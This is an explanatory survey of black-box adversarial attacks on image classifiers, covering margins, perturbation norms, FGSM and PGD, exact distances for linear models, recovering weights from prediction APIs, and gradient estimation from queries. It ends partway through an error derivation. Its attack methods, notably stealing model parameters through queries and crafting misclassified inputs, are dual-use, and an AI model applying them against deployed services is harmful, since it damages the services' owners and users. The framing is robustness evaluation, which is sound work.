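# Black-box attacks and the robustness of linear, kernel and neural classifiers

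## Classifiers, perturbations and what the attacker can see

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Small deliberate changes to an input can make an otherwise accurate classifier err, and researchers call the changed inputs adversarial examples. A black-box attack searches for such changes using only the classifier's answers to queries. People run these attacks to find out what an outsider could do to a deployed system, or to measure robustness, meaning how much an input can change before the classifier assigns it to a different class.

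The online service MetaMind trained a neural network on labelled data that customers uploaded, then let them submit new inputs and returned only the predicted labels. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images 28 pixels on a side. After 36 hours they had a classifier with a reported accuracy of 94.97%, but they never saw its architecture, weights or training algorithm. They trained their own network, called a substitute model, on MetaMind's answers and used it to work out how to alter the 10,000 MNIST test images, changing pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered images, though it would presumably have mislabelled about 5% without the alterations.

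The accuracy under this attack was about 16%. A better attack might have lowered accuracy nearly as much with a change of 0.1, and a different type of classifier might have stayed more accurate on the same digits. Checking either possibility requires some definitions.

### Three score functions

Before it picks a label, a classifier computes a number for each class, the score, and the label is the class with the highest score. Write f_k(x) for the score of class k at input x, where x is the list of pixel values (784 of them for an MNIST digit). If y is the correct class, the margin is the score of y minus the highest other score:

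m(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x)

The classifier is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. Many attacks work on the margin directly. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, gives the same expression as the quantity that one well-known attack is designed to lower. With two classes, a single score f(x) is enough. Its sign is the prediction, the correct label y is +1 or −1, and the margin is replaced by y·f(x).

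A linear classifier has the score

f(x) = w·x + b

A linear classifier scores an image by multiplying each pixel by a fixed weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. Raising a given pixel by 0.1 therefore shifts the score by the same amount whatever the rest of the image looks like. With several classes, each class has its own weights w and constant b.

A kernel machine compares the input with the training points x₁, …, xₙ:

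f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K(x, xᵢ) measures the similarity between the input and a training point, and αᵢ is a weight that training has to find (one number per class if there are several). Two kernels matter most in what follows, and Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use both in a large comparison with neural networks:

Gaussian: K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²)

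Laplacian: K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖ / σ)

The symbol ‖x − z‖ is the straight-line distance between two images, and σ is the kernel width, the distance over which similarity fades. The Gaussian similarity falls from 0.61 at a distance of one width to 0.01 at three widths, while the Laplacian falls from 0.37 to 0.05. The Laplacian kernel therefore drops more steeply right next to a training point but has a longer tail. With a small width, only very near training points have much effect for either kernel. Each prediction requires a comparison with every training point, which is slow on large datasets. This is one reason for using random-feature classifiers, which are linear classifiers on randomly drawn nonlinear features that approximate a kernel machine.

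A neural network passes the input through a chain of functions, or layers, g₁ to gₙ, with weights θ₁ to θₙ:

f(x) = gₙ(θₙ, … g₂(θ₂, g₁(θ₁, x)))

Each layer of a neural network takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. A network that uses this function is piecewise linear, meaning that within each region of input space every score has the form w·x + b, with w and b changing from one region to the next. Most networks finally convert the scores f_k to probabilities with the softmax formula, p_k = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(f_j).

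Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when scores disagree with the correct labels. The kernel models are named according to the loss they use. The last three columns of the table below show the loss for an input that is confidently correct, one that is only just comfortably correct, and one that is misclassified.

| Loss | Formula (two classes) | Kernel model | y·f(x) = 3 | y·f(x) = 1 | y·f(x) = −1 |
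|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) | support vector machine (SVM) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) | kernel logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Square | (y − f(x))² | kernel ridge regression | 4 | 0 | 4 |

All three models compute the score as a weighted sum of similarities, but training gives them different weights αᵢ. Each is also trained with a penalty (the "ridge" in ridge regression) that keeps the function from varying too sharply. When the label is +1, the square loss is as high for a score of 3 as for a score of −1, so it pulls scores towards exactly +1 and −1. The hinge loss is flat once y·f(x) passes 1. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so increasing the margin always lowers it a little. A margin of 2 may therefore be enormous for one model and ordinary for another, but models can be compared by the size of the change that brings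 the margin below zero.

### Norms and budgets

The attacker adds a change δ to the input x, so the classifier receives x + δ. Most papers measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The l2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use, measured in the norm the evaluator has stated. An l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. Under an l2 budget, a big change to a few pixels leaves less for the rest.

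Budgets on images are often written as fractions such as 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is therefore eight grey levels, about 3% of the range. The natural lower limit is one level. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the image format discards anything finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a smaller change. Units can differ even within one paper. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give their budget for MNIST as 0.3, on the 0-to-1 scale, and their budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. The MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large. The difference is defensible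 because MNIST pixels are close to pure ink or no ink, and people can often still read a digit after a change of 0.3.

A claim that a classifier is "robust to 0.3" is meaningful only if it names the norm, because l2 and l-infinity budgets do not convert usefully into each other. If every one of the 784 pixels in a digit moves by 0.3, the change has an l2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) puts the median l2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label at less than 9. An l2 budget of 8.4 would let an attacker turn many digits very nearly into other digits, while an l-infinity budget of 0.3 permits changes of the same l2 length that leave the digit readable.

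Neither norm captures everything a real attacker might do, such as rotating an image or putting a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues accept this but defend norm budgets, arguing that a model that fails even against these small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

### Robust accuracy and minimal distortion

There are two ways to measure robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no change within a fixed budget ε makes the classifier err. Minimal distortion is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err on a given input. Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly, is robust accuracy at a budget of zero.

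Minimal distortion and robust accuracy carry the same information if they are known for every input and at every budget. Suppose four images have minimal distortions of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2 in the l-infinity norm. The classifier gets the first one wrong, so clean accuracy is 75%. At a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the second image can also be misclassified, and robust accuracy is 50%. At 0.1 it is 25%. Sorting the distortions gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. The curves of two models can cross, so a comparison at a single budget can depend on which budget is chosen. An evaluator with a fixed-budget attack can approximate minimal distortion by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval between a budget at which the attack fails and one at which it succeeds. Yadav and colleagues do this for several hundred images per dataset.

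Both definitions cover all possible changes, and no attack tries them all. A successful attack produces an altered input that anyone can check, which proves that the minimal distortion is no larger than the change made. If an attack fails, the evaluator cannot tell from the failure alone whether the input is safe or the search was poor. Attacks therefore give only upper bounds on robust accuracy and minimal distortion. Trying many random changes does not help much. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, for a system that fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

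Sometimes it can be proved that an attack failed because it was weak. At an l-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper on robust training that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That budget allowed the grey square, but the evaluation's attack, a single gradient step, did not find it. Most cases are less obvious. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes a history of published defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

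### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute any derivative of any score. NIST's definition also includes the training data. An attacker with black-box access can only query the model. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the scores or probabilities for each submitted input. In a label-only attack, which NIST calls "decision-based", the attacker sees only the predicted label, as with MetaMind. There are also intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

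An attacker can learn much more from scores than from labels. Scores change slightly when the input changes slightly, so querying two nearby points shows whether the margin grows or shrinks between them. Unrounded softmax probabilities are just as useful, because log p_y − log p_k equals f_y − f_k exactly, which lets the attacker recover the margin. A label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary, so almost everywhere a small step returns the same label and gives the attacker no information about which direction to move.

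An evaluator who owns the model has no reason to test it without using the weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing as the default, since robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse. Black-box attacks are still a useful check. They should do worse than white-box attacks, so if they do better, something is wrong with the white-box result.

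### FGSM and PGD

The standard white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. It is a list with one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel increases. For a network the loss is normally the cross-entropy, −log p_y, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. The gradient-sign attack (FGSM, for "fast gradient sign method"), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

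x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the loss gradient. This is the best possible move in the l-infinity norm if the loss is linear over the whole budget, and also for any linear classifier with two classes. In other cases, FGSM relies on the signs at the starting point staying correct, or mostly correct, all the way to the corner of the l-infinity box.

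Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks were close enough to linear for FGSM to work, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples on MNIST at a budget of 0.25. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption directly by tracing the linear patches along the line from an input to its FGSM example. The two ends lay in different patches, and the line crossed more patches than a line in a random direction did, so the assumption is not strictly true. The attack can still work because it needs only the signs of the gradient's components, not their exact values, but success on one network does not guarantee success on another.

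Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many small steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The attack computes a new gradient at each point. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which returns the perturbed input to the allowed budget. In the l-infinity norm, the projection moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit, and brings values outside the 0-to-1 range back inside it. In the l2 norm, it shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer. PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget, and an evaluator can run it again from other starting points and keep the worst result.

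PGD needs the loss to be roughly linear only over one small step. But it assumes that the gradient points in a useful direction at every step, and that the maximum it reaches is about as high as any other within the budget. Mądry and colleagues have some evidence for the second assumption. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. However, they tested only neural networks and very few images, and they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima could exist where gradient methods do not find them. The first assumption can fail. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, an experimental study (2017) of malicious PDF detection, neural networks looked much harder to attack than SVMs, partly because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so gradient descent could not start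 for many files.

How much the choice of attack matters shows up in the accuracies that Mądry and colleagues report for two networks trained to resist PGD:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

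The networks are the same in every row, so each network's figures are all upper bounds on one unknown robust accuracy, and the lowest is the tightest. On CIFAR-10, stopping at FGSM would have overstated robustness by at least ten percentage points. The size and number of steps also matter. The MNIST attack used steps of 0.01, so 40 steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the allowed range is up to 0.6 wide. A pixel that starts near one end of a range that wide cannot reach the other end in 40 steps, which may explain part of the further drop in accuracy at 100 steps.

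Both attacks need a gradient, which a black-box attacker does not have. Their formulas work with a gradient from any source, so the attacker can use an estimate from queries instead.

### The evaluator's decisions

The evaluator first checks whether the classifier is linear, because a formula then gives the minimal distortion and no search is needed. If the classifier is nonlinear and its scores are available, the evaluator decides how to estimate a gradient from them, how many queries to use, and what objective the attack should lower with that estimate. If only labels are available, the evaluator chooses between searching along the decision boundary and training a substitute model. Once an attack has failed, the evaluator must decide which checks would expose gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although misclassified inputs lie nearby. Kernel machines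 have additional settings to consider, most importantly the kernel width. To compare model families, the evaluator then decides which conditions to hold equal and, finally, how much of the measured difference to believe.

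## Calculating the answer for a linear classifier

An evaluator can calculate the exact minimal distortion of a linear classifier from its weights with one division. An attack gives only an upper bound on this distance.

### The distance to the boundary

With two classes the score is f(x) = w·x + b, so a change δ adds w·δ to the score whatever the input is. To reach the decision boundary, the attacker needs w·δ = −f(x). Suppose no feature may change by more than t. Feature i can then shift the score by at most t·|wᵢ|, and all the features together can shift it by at most t·‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker reaches the boundary when t·‖w‖₁ equals |f(x)|, so the l-infinity distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁. The same reasoning gives a general formula:

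minimal distortion = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

The dual norm of w is the largest shift in the score that a change of size 1 can produce. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the formula for all l_p norms, including l2 and l-infinity.

Take w = (3, −4), b = 1 and x = (2, 1). The score is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Smallest change | Distance in the example |
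|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | straight-line length, 5 | (−0.36, 0.48), along w | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| l-infinity | sum of absolute weights, 7 | (−3/7, 3/7), every feature equally | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| l1 (sum of absolute changes) | largest absolute weight, 4 | (0, 0.75), one feature only | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each of these changes brings the score to exactly zero, and any further step in the same direction makes it negative.

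The l-infinity solution is also the gradient-sign step. For the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the input is a positive number times −y·w, so FGSM moves the input to x − ε·y·sign(w). This lowers y·f(x) by ε·‖w‖₁, the most that any change within the budget can. An input is therefore classified correctly under every l-infinity attack of size ε exactly when y·f(x) is greater than ε·‖w‖₁, and robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that meet this condition. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, a linear classifier fitted with the logistic loss, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after a gradient-sign step of 0.25. Because FGSM is the best attack on this model, another attack of the same size could hardly have raised the error rate further.

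The choice of loss affects FGSM even on a linear classifier. In the example, suppose the correct label is +1, so y·f(x) = 3. The hinge loss is flat above 1, so its gradient is zero and FGSM does not move the input. The square loss grows as the score rises further above 1, so FGSM pushes the score up, away from the boundary. An evaluator avoids both failures by reducing the margin y·f(x) directly instead of increasing the training loss.

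The formula also does not account for the limits on pixel values. A black pixel cannot get darker, so it contributes nothing if lowering the margin would require darkening it. If pixel i can move by at most rᵢ in the direction that lowers the margin, a budget of ε lowers the margin by the sum of |wᵢ|·min(ε, rᵢ), and the evaluator raises ε until this sum equals the margin. The answer is still exact, and for MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1, it can be well above the simple formula's answer.

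With several classes, each wrong class k has its own boundary with the correct class y, at a distance of (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) divided by the dual norm of w_y − w_k. The minimal distortion is the smallest of these distances, and the nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 2 points with a weight difference of dual norm 1 is at a distance of 2, while a class that trails by 3 points with a weight difference of dual norm 5 is at a distance of 0.6. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses this ratio to choose which class to target. FGSM on the cross-entropy loss is no longer exact, because its gradient mixes the weight differences for all the wrong classes. Taking the sign step separately for each wrong class and keeping the best result restores the exact answer.

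An attacker who wants one particular wrong label has a harder problem, because that class must outscore all the others. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) attacks the linear output layer of networks that classify by human-readable concepts, and gives a one-line matrix solution. This solution makes every other class score below the target class by exactly the same set amount, which can require a larger change than necessary.

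### Recovering the weights from scores

A black-box attacker does not know w or b but can calculate them from the classifier's scores. An all-black image has every pixel at zero, so its score is b. An image with only pixel i set to 1 has a score of b + wᵢ. This takes d + 1 queries for d features, or 785 for a 28 by 28 image. In the two-feature example, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have scores of 1, 4 and −3, so b = 1, and subtracting it from the other two scores gives w = (3, −4). Other sets of d + 1 inputs also work, as long as the resulting equations are independent. The attacker can then calculate the minimal distortion of any image without another query, so hiding the parameters does not protect the classifier if its scores are visible.

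Many services return a probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)) instead of the score f, which can be recovered as the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regression models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies matched the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. They also copied a ten-class digit classifier hosted by Amazon, using one query per unknown parameter (64 weights and a bias for each of ten classes). The 650 queries took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. With precise probabilities, 65 queries would have been enough, because log p_y − log p_k is linear in the input for a softmax model. Those 65 queries determine every difference between class scores, and the labels depend only on these differences.

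A tester who uses probabilities without converting them to log-odds can mistake a linear classifier for a robust one. At a score of 10 the probability is 0.99995, and lowering the score to 9 changes it by less than 0.0001. If the service rounds to three decimals, it returns 1.000 in both cases, and the classifier appears not to respond to the change. Converting to log-odds recovers the score only if the service returns enough digits. With five decimals, a score of 10 is recovered as 9.9. With four, the probability rounds to 1.0000 and the log-odds are infinite.

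Ordinary computer arithmetic has the same effect at higher scores. In 32-bit numbers, p rounds to exactly 1 once the score passes about 17. If the service also returns the probability of the other class, the tester should use the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, because 32-bit numbers represent values near 0 much more finely than values near 1.

Rounding distorts the log-odds least when the probability is near one half, and an attacker can choose inputs that give such probabilities. In the two-feature example, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.73, 0.98 and 0.05 for the three queries. The attacker then calculates b = 0.99 and w = (2.90, −3.94) from the log-odds, and gets an l-infinity distance of 0.417 instead of 0.429. A change of 0.417 leaves the true score at 0.08, so the attack narrowly fails, but a slightly larger change succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues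 found that rounding to four or five decimals did not make softmax models harder to copy. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone, which take many more queries.

### How small weights add up

The l-infinity distance is the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and an image classifier has many weights. Suppose a classifier has 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05, and gives an image a score of 3. Its l-infinity distance is 3 / 39.2, or 0.077. Changing one pixel by 0.077 shifts the score by less than 0.004, but changing all 784 pixels by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, shifts it by 3. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that if the average absolute weight is m and there are n features, a budget of ε shifts the score by ε·m·n.

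This rule does not by itself show that larger images are easier to attack, since ordinary scores may also grow with the number of pixels. For a fixed l2 distance, the l-infinity distance is smaller when the classifier spreads its decision over many pixels. If all the weights have the same magnitude, ‖w‖₁ is √d times the l2 length of w, so the l-infinity distance is the l2 distance divided by √d. If the classifier uses only one pixel, the two distances are equal, however large the image.

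*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example of how an accurate classifier can end up in this position. Each image contains one line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels, without using the direction of the line. With a = 0.1/√d, its l2 distance is 0.1 at every image size. Its l-infinity distance is a, which is 0.02 for a 5 by 5 image and 0.002, or about half a grey level, for a 50 by 50 image. Fawzi and colleagues prove that no perfectly accurate linear classifier has a larger average l2 distance on this task. More generally, when the classes are equally common and b = 0, the average l2 distance of a perfectly accurate linear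 classifier is at most half the distance between the two class means.

Random noise is a poor way to detect this weakness. Fawzi and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, random noise must be larger than the best attack by a factor proportional to √d to change the label even occasionally. By their theorem, the factor is between about 9 and 19 for 784 pixels and a 1% chance of changing the label. They measured it for a linear SVM that separates handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. The average l2 distance was 0.08 for their attack and 0.97 for random noise, so testing with noise alone would have overstated this classifier's robustness by a factor of 12.

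Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the same adding-up explains adversarial examples in neural networks. The arithmetic is certain only for linear models.

### Regularisation as protection against disturbances

Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every score by ten but does not move the boundary, so small weights alone do not make a classifier robust. The hinge loss sets a scale because it is positive for every training point whose margin is below 1. A point with a margin of exactly 1 is 1 / (dual norm of w) from the boundary, so an SVM's penalty on the size of w favours boundaries further from the training points.

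Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, turned this observation into an exact equivalence. Suppose there are m training points and no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly. Then the following two problems have the same solutions:

- minimise over w and b the largest value of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)) over all disturbances (δ₁, …, δₘ) in the set T
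- minimise over w and b the value of c·‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The uncertainty set T contains every combination of disturbances whose sizes add up to at most c:

‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ c

The norm that measures the disturbances is the dual of the norm in the penalty. An l2 penalty corresponds to l2 disturbances, and a penalty on the sum of absolute weights corresponds to l-infinity disturbances.

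The proof first shows that the total loss can rise by at most c·‖w‖, because a disturbance δᵢ lowers the margin of point i by at most ‖δᵢ‖·‖w‖ and the hinge loss rises by no more than the margin falls. An adversary can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, where the hinge loss rises by exactly as much as the margin falls. Such a point exists for every choice of w and b because the data are not separable.

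All the training points share the budget c, which limits what the theorem means for an attack. The usual SVM minimises ½‖w‖² + C·(total hinge loss), where the user chooses C. Comparing derivatives shows that its solution also solves the second problem above with c = ‖w‖/C. If C = 1, ‖w‖ = 5 and there are 10,000 training images, the total budget is 5, or 0.0005 per image on average. An attacker at test time, however, can perturb every image by up to ε.

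Xu and colleagues see the shared budget as an advantage, because preparing for the worst disturbance of every point at once is too cautious when the disturbances are random noise. Such caution is appropriate for adversarial attacks. To train for them, one subtracts ε times the dual norm of w from the margin inside each point's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues derive the logistic version of this objective and note that its effect fades once the model classifies the training points confidently, unlike the effect of an ordinary weight penalty.

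Later work sometimes cites the equivalence without its conditions. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) describes robust training of SVMs as equivalent to regularisation, then gives each training point its own uncertainty set, a case that the theorem of Xu and colleagues does not cover.

The result extends to kernel machines because a kernel machine is a linear classifier in a feature space, which often has infinitely many dimensions. The kernel K corresponds to a map Φ from inputs to this space, with K(x, z) = Φ(x)·Φ(z). The equivalence holds with Φ(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ, and the disturbances then move points in feature space. It again requires that the data are not separable. With a Gaussian kernel, distinct training points are always separable in feature space, so the regularised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case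 loss.

However, an attacker changes the input, and a small input change can move the feature point a long way. For a kernel with K(x, x) = 1, changing x to x + δ moves the feature point by √(2 − 2K(x, x + δ)). An l2 input change of 0.1 moves it by 0.10 with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, by 0.89 with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1, and by 0.44 with a Laplacian kernel of width 1. With either type of kernel, no input change moves it by more than √2. The same feature-space guarantee can therefore cover a sizeable input change for one kernel and almost none for another.

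Xu and colleagues give the extreme case of a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Any change to an input, however small, moves its feature point by √2. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training data perfectly, but it gives every new input the same label.

For continuous kernels such as the Gaussian, a guarantee in feature space implies some guarantee for inputs, after conversion with the formula above. The converted guarantee is usually pessimistic, because most points in feature space do not correspond to any input. An appendix to the paper wrongly states that the two kinds of disturbance are equally harmful for kernels that depend only on distance. If w = Φ(x), for example, the score is already at its highest at x, so no change to the input can raise it, but a move in feature space can.

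### A test case for attack code

Errors in attack code are common enough to distort published results. *AttackBench* (2024) compares implementations of the same attacks and rates each by its optimality, meaning how close its results come to the best that any tested attack achieved. Among l1 attacks, one library's version of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 96 out of 100, while another library's version scored 3. The second version still made the classifier err on 94% of inputs, but with much larger changes than necessary, so a tester who looked only at the success rate would have missed the fault. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) summarises the same benchmark of 102 attacks and reports a fall from 90.9% to 26% between two libraries' versions of one attack on CIFAR-10.

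For neural networks, the benchmark can compare an attack only with the best other attack. For a linear classifier, the true distance can be calculated, so an evaluator should run new attack code on one first and check that it reproduces that distance. Even the two-feature example can help to identify particular faults. Its correct l-infinity distance is 0.43, and the table lists likely causes of other results.

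| Reported l-infinity distance | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | the code follows the gradient itself instead of its sign |
| 0.60 | the code solves the l2 problem |
| 0.61 | the code finds the right change but reports its l2 length |
| 0.75 | the code changes only the feature with the largest weight |
| No success at any budget | the code uses the hinge or square loss |
| Less than 0.43 | the code measures the change wrongly, perhaps after rescaling the input |

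PGD can also fail if it takes too few steps. For example, 40 steps of 0.01 from the unmodified input do not reach this boundary. The evaluator also has to turn off clipping to the 0-to-1 range, because clipping changes (2, 1) to (1, 1), where the score is already zero.

A second test should have as many features as the real input. The classifier with 784 weights of ±0.05 is a good choice, with every pixel starting at 0.5 and b set to make the score 3. The l-infinity distance is then 0.077 and the l2 distance is 2.14, and neither solution reaches the pixel limits. For a black-box attack, the evaluator should hide the weights and send queries through the real test's interface, including any conversion to probabilities and any rounding. Without rounding, the difference between two scores gives the exact slope along the line between the two inputs for any step size, so a wrong slope points to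 a fault in the code.

Code that passes this test can still fail on a nonlinear classifier. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the test cannot show whether the attack works with curved boundaries or flat regions. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) applies a similar idea to neural networks. It modifies a network into a two-class classifier for which every test input is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. The original attack on one published defence found such an example only 4% of the time, which is strong evidence that the attack was too weak to support the claim of robustness. Some weak attacks passed this test too.

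## Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker can recover a linear digit classifier with 785 queries, but from the same queries to a nonlinear classifier, the attacker learns only how the score changes around one input. The gradient changes after each step of the attack, so the attacker has to measure it again. The attacker therefore tries to find a useful direction with far fewer queries than there are features.

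Let f(x) be the function whose gradient the attacker wants to estimate. It can be the score of a two-class model, the margin or the loss, as long as the attacker can compute it from the classifier's outputs.

### One feature at a time

The most direct method is central differences. The attacker raises feature i by a small step h, lowers it by the same step, and divides the difference in score by the distance between the two inputs:

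ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and ĝᵢ is the estimate of entry i of the gradient. In the earlier linear example, w = (3, −4), b = 1 and x = (2, 1). With h = 0.1, raising and then lowering the first feature by h gives scores of 3.3 and 2.7, so the slope is 0.6/0.2 = 3. Doing the same to the second feature gives 2.6 and 3.4, so the slope is −0.8/0.2 = −4.

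A one-sided difference, (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h, takes d + 1 queries for d features, because all the features share the query at x. A central difference takes 2d. On a curved score, the error of a one-sided difference is proportional to h, while the error of a central difference is proportional to h², because second-order curvature changes both of its scores equally and cancels when the attacker subtracts them.

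Estimating one gradient by central differences takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Inception-v3, a network for the large photograph collection ImageNet, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 input features, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that a query to this network takes tens of milliseconds. If each query took 20 milliseconds and they ran one after another, a single gradient would take about three hours. The ZOO attack avoids this by measuring and updating only 128 features at a time.

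### Random directions

The attacker can also move all the features at once along a direction u and measure the slope in that direction:

s = (f(x + h·u) − f(x − h·u)) / 2h

The slope s is approximately u·∇f(x), and exactly u·w for a linear score. Multiplying the direction by its slope gives a gradient estimate, ĝ = s·u. The attacker averages these estimates over m random directions, which takes 2m queries.

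In the example, the direction (1, 1) has a slope of 3 − 4 = −1, so the estimate is (−1, −1). The direction (1, −1) has a slope of 7 and gives (7, −7). The average of the two estimates is (3, −4), which is exactly w because the directions are perpendicular and there are only two features. An attacker who drew (1, 1) twice would still have (−1, −1). The method saves no queries here, since central differences also need four. It saves queries only when d is large and the attacker uses far fewer than d directions.

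SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) draws each entry of u as +1 or −1 with equal probability. Yadav and colleagues average SPSA estimates over m directions for the black-box check in their study of kernel machines.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) draw each entry from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, derive the estimator by a different route. They replace f(x) with its average over a Gaussian cloud of inputs centred on x, and differentiate the average:

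J(x) = E[f(x + σu)]

∇J(x) = E[f(x + σu)·u] / σ

The factor u/σ is the gradient of the logarithm of the cloud's density with respect to its centre. This formula needs only one query per direction, but it is very noisy. In the example, f(x) = 3 and the gradient has length 5. With σ = 0.001, every sample contains the term 3u/0.001, or 3,000u. This term averages to zero, but the attacker would need about 720,000 samples for the average of the term to be typically as short as the gradient. Querying x − σu as well as x + σu cancels the term exactly and gives the central difference above with h = σ.

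Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and use 50 queries per gradient estimate, one for each of 25 directions and their opposites. Their attacks on Inception-v3, each aimed at a particular wrong class, took a median of 11,550 queries. That is enough for 231 gradient estimates, and is about 2% of the queries that central differences need for a single estimate.

Papers use the names SPSA and NES inconsistently. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues) describes SPSA as a special case of NES with Gaussian directions, so a reader has to check which distribution an "SPSA" result used. The choice of distribution makes very little difference to the error.

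### How large the error is

For a linear score, the error of SPSA can be worked out exactly. With one direction Δ, the estimate for feature i is

ĝᵢ = (w·Δ)Δᵢ = wᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} wⱼΔⱼΔᵢ

The first term is the correct answer, because Δᵢ² = 1. Every other term is the weight of another feature with a random sign. These terms average to zero, so the estimate is right on average, but their expected squared sum is ‖w‖² − wᵢ², where ‖w‖ is the l2 length of w. Adding this up over all d features gives (d − 1)‖w‖². Averaging over m independent directions divides it by m:

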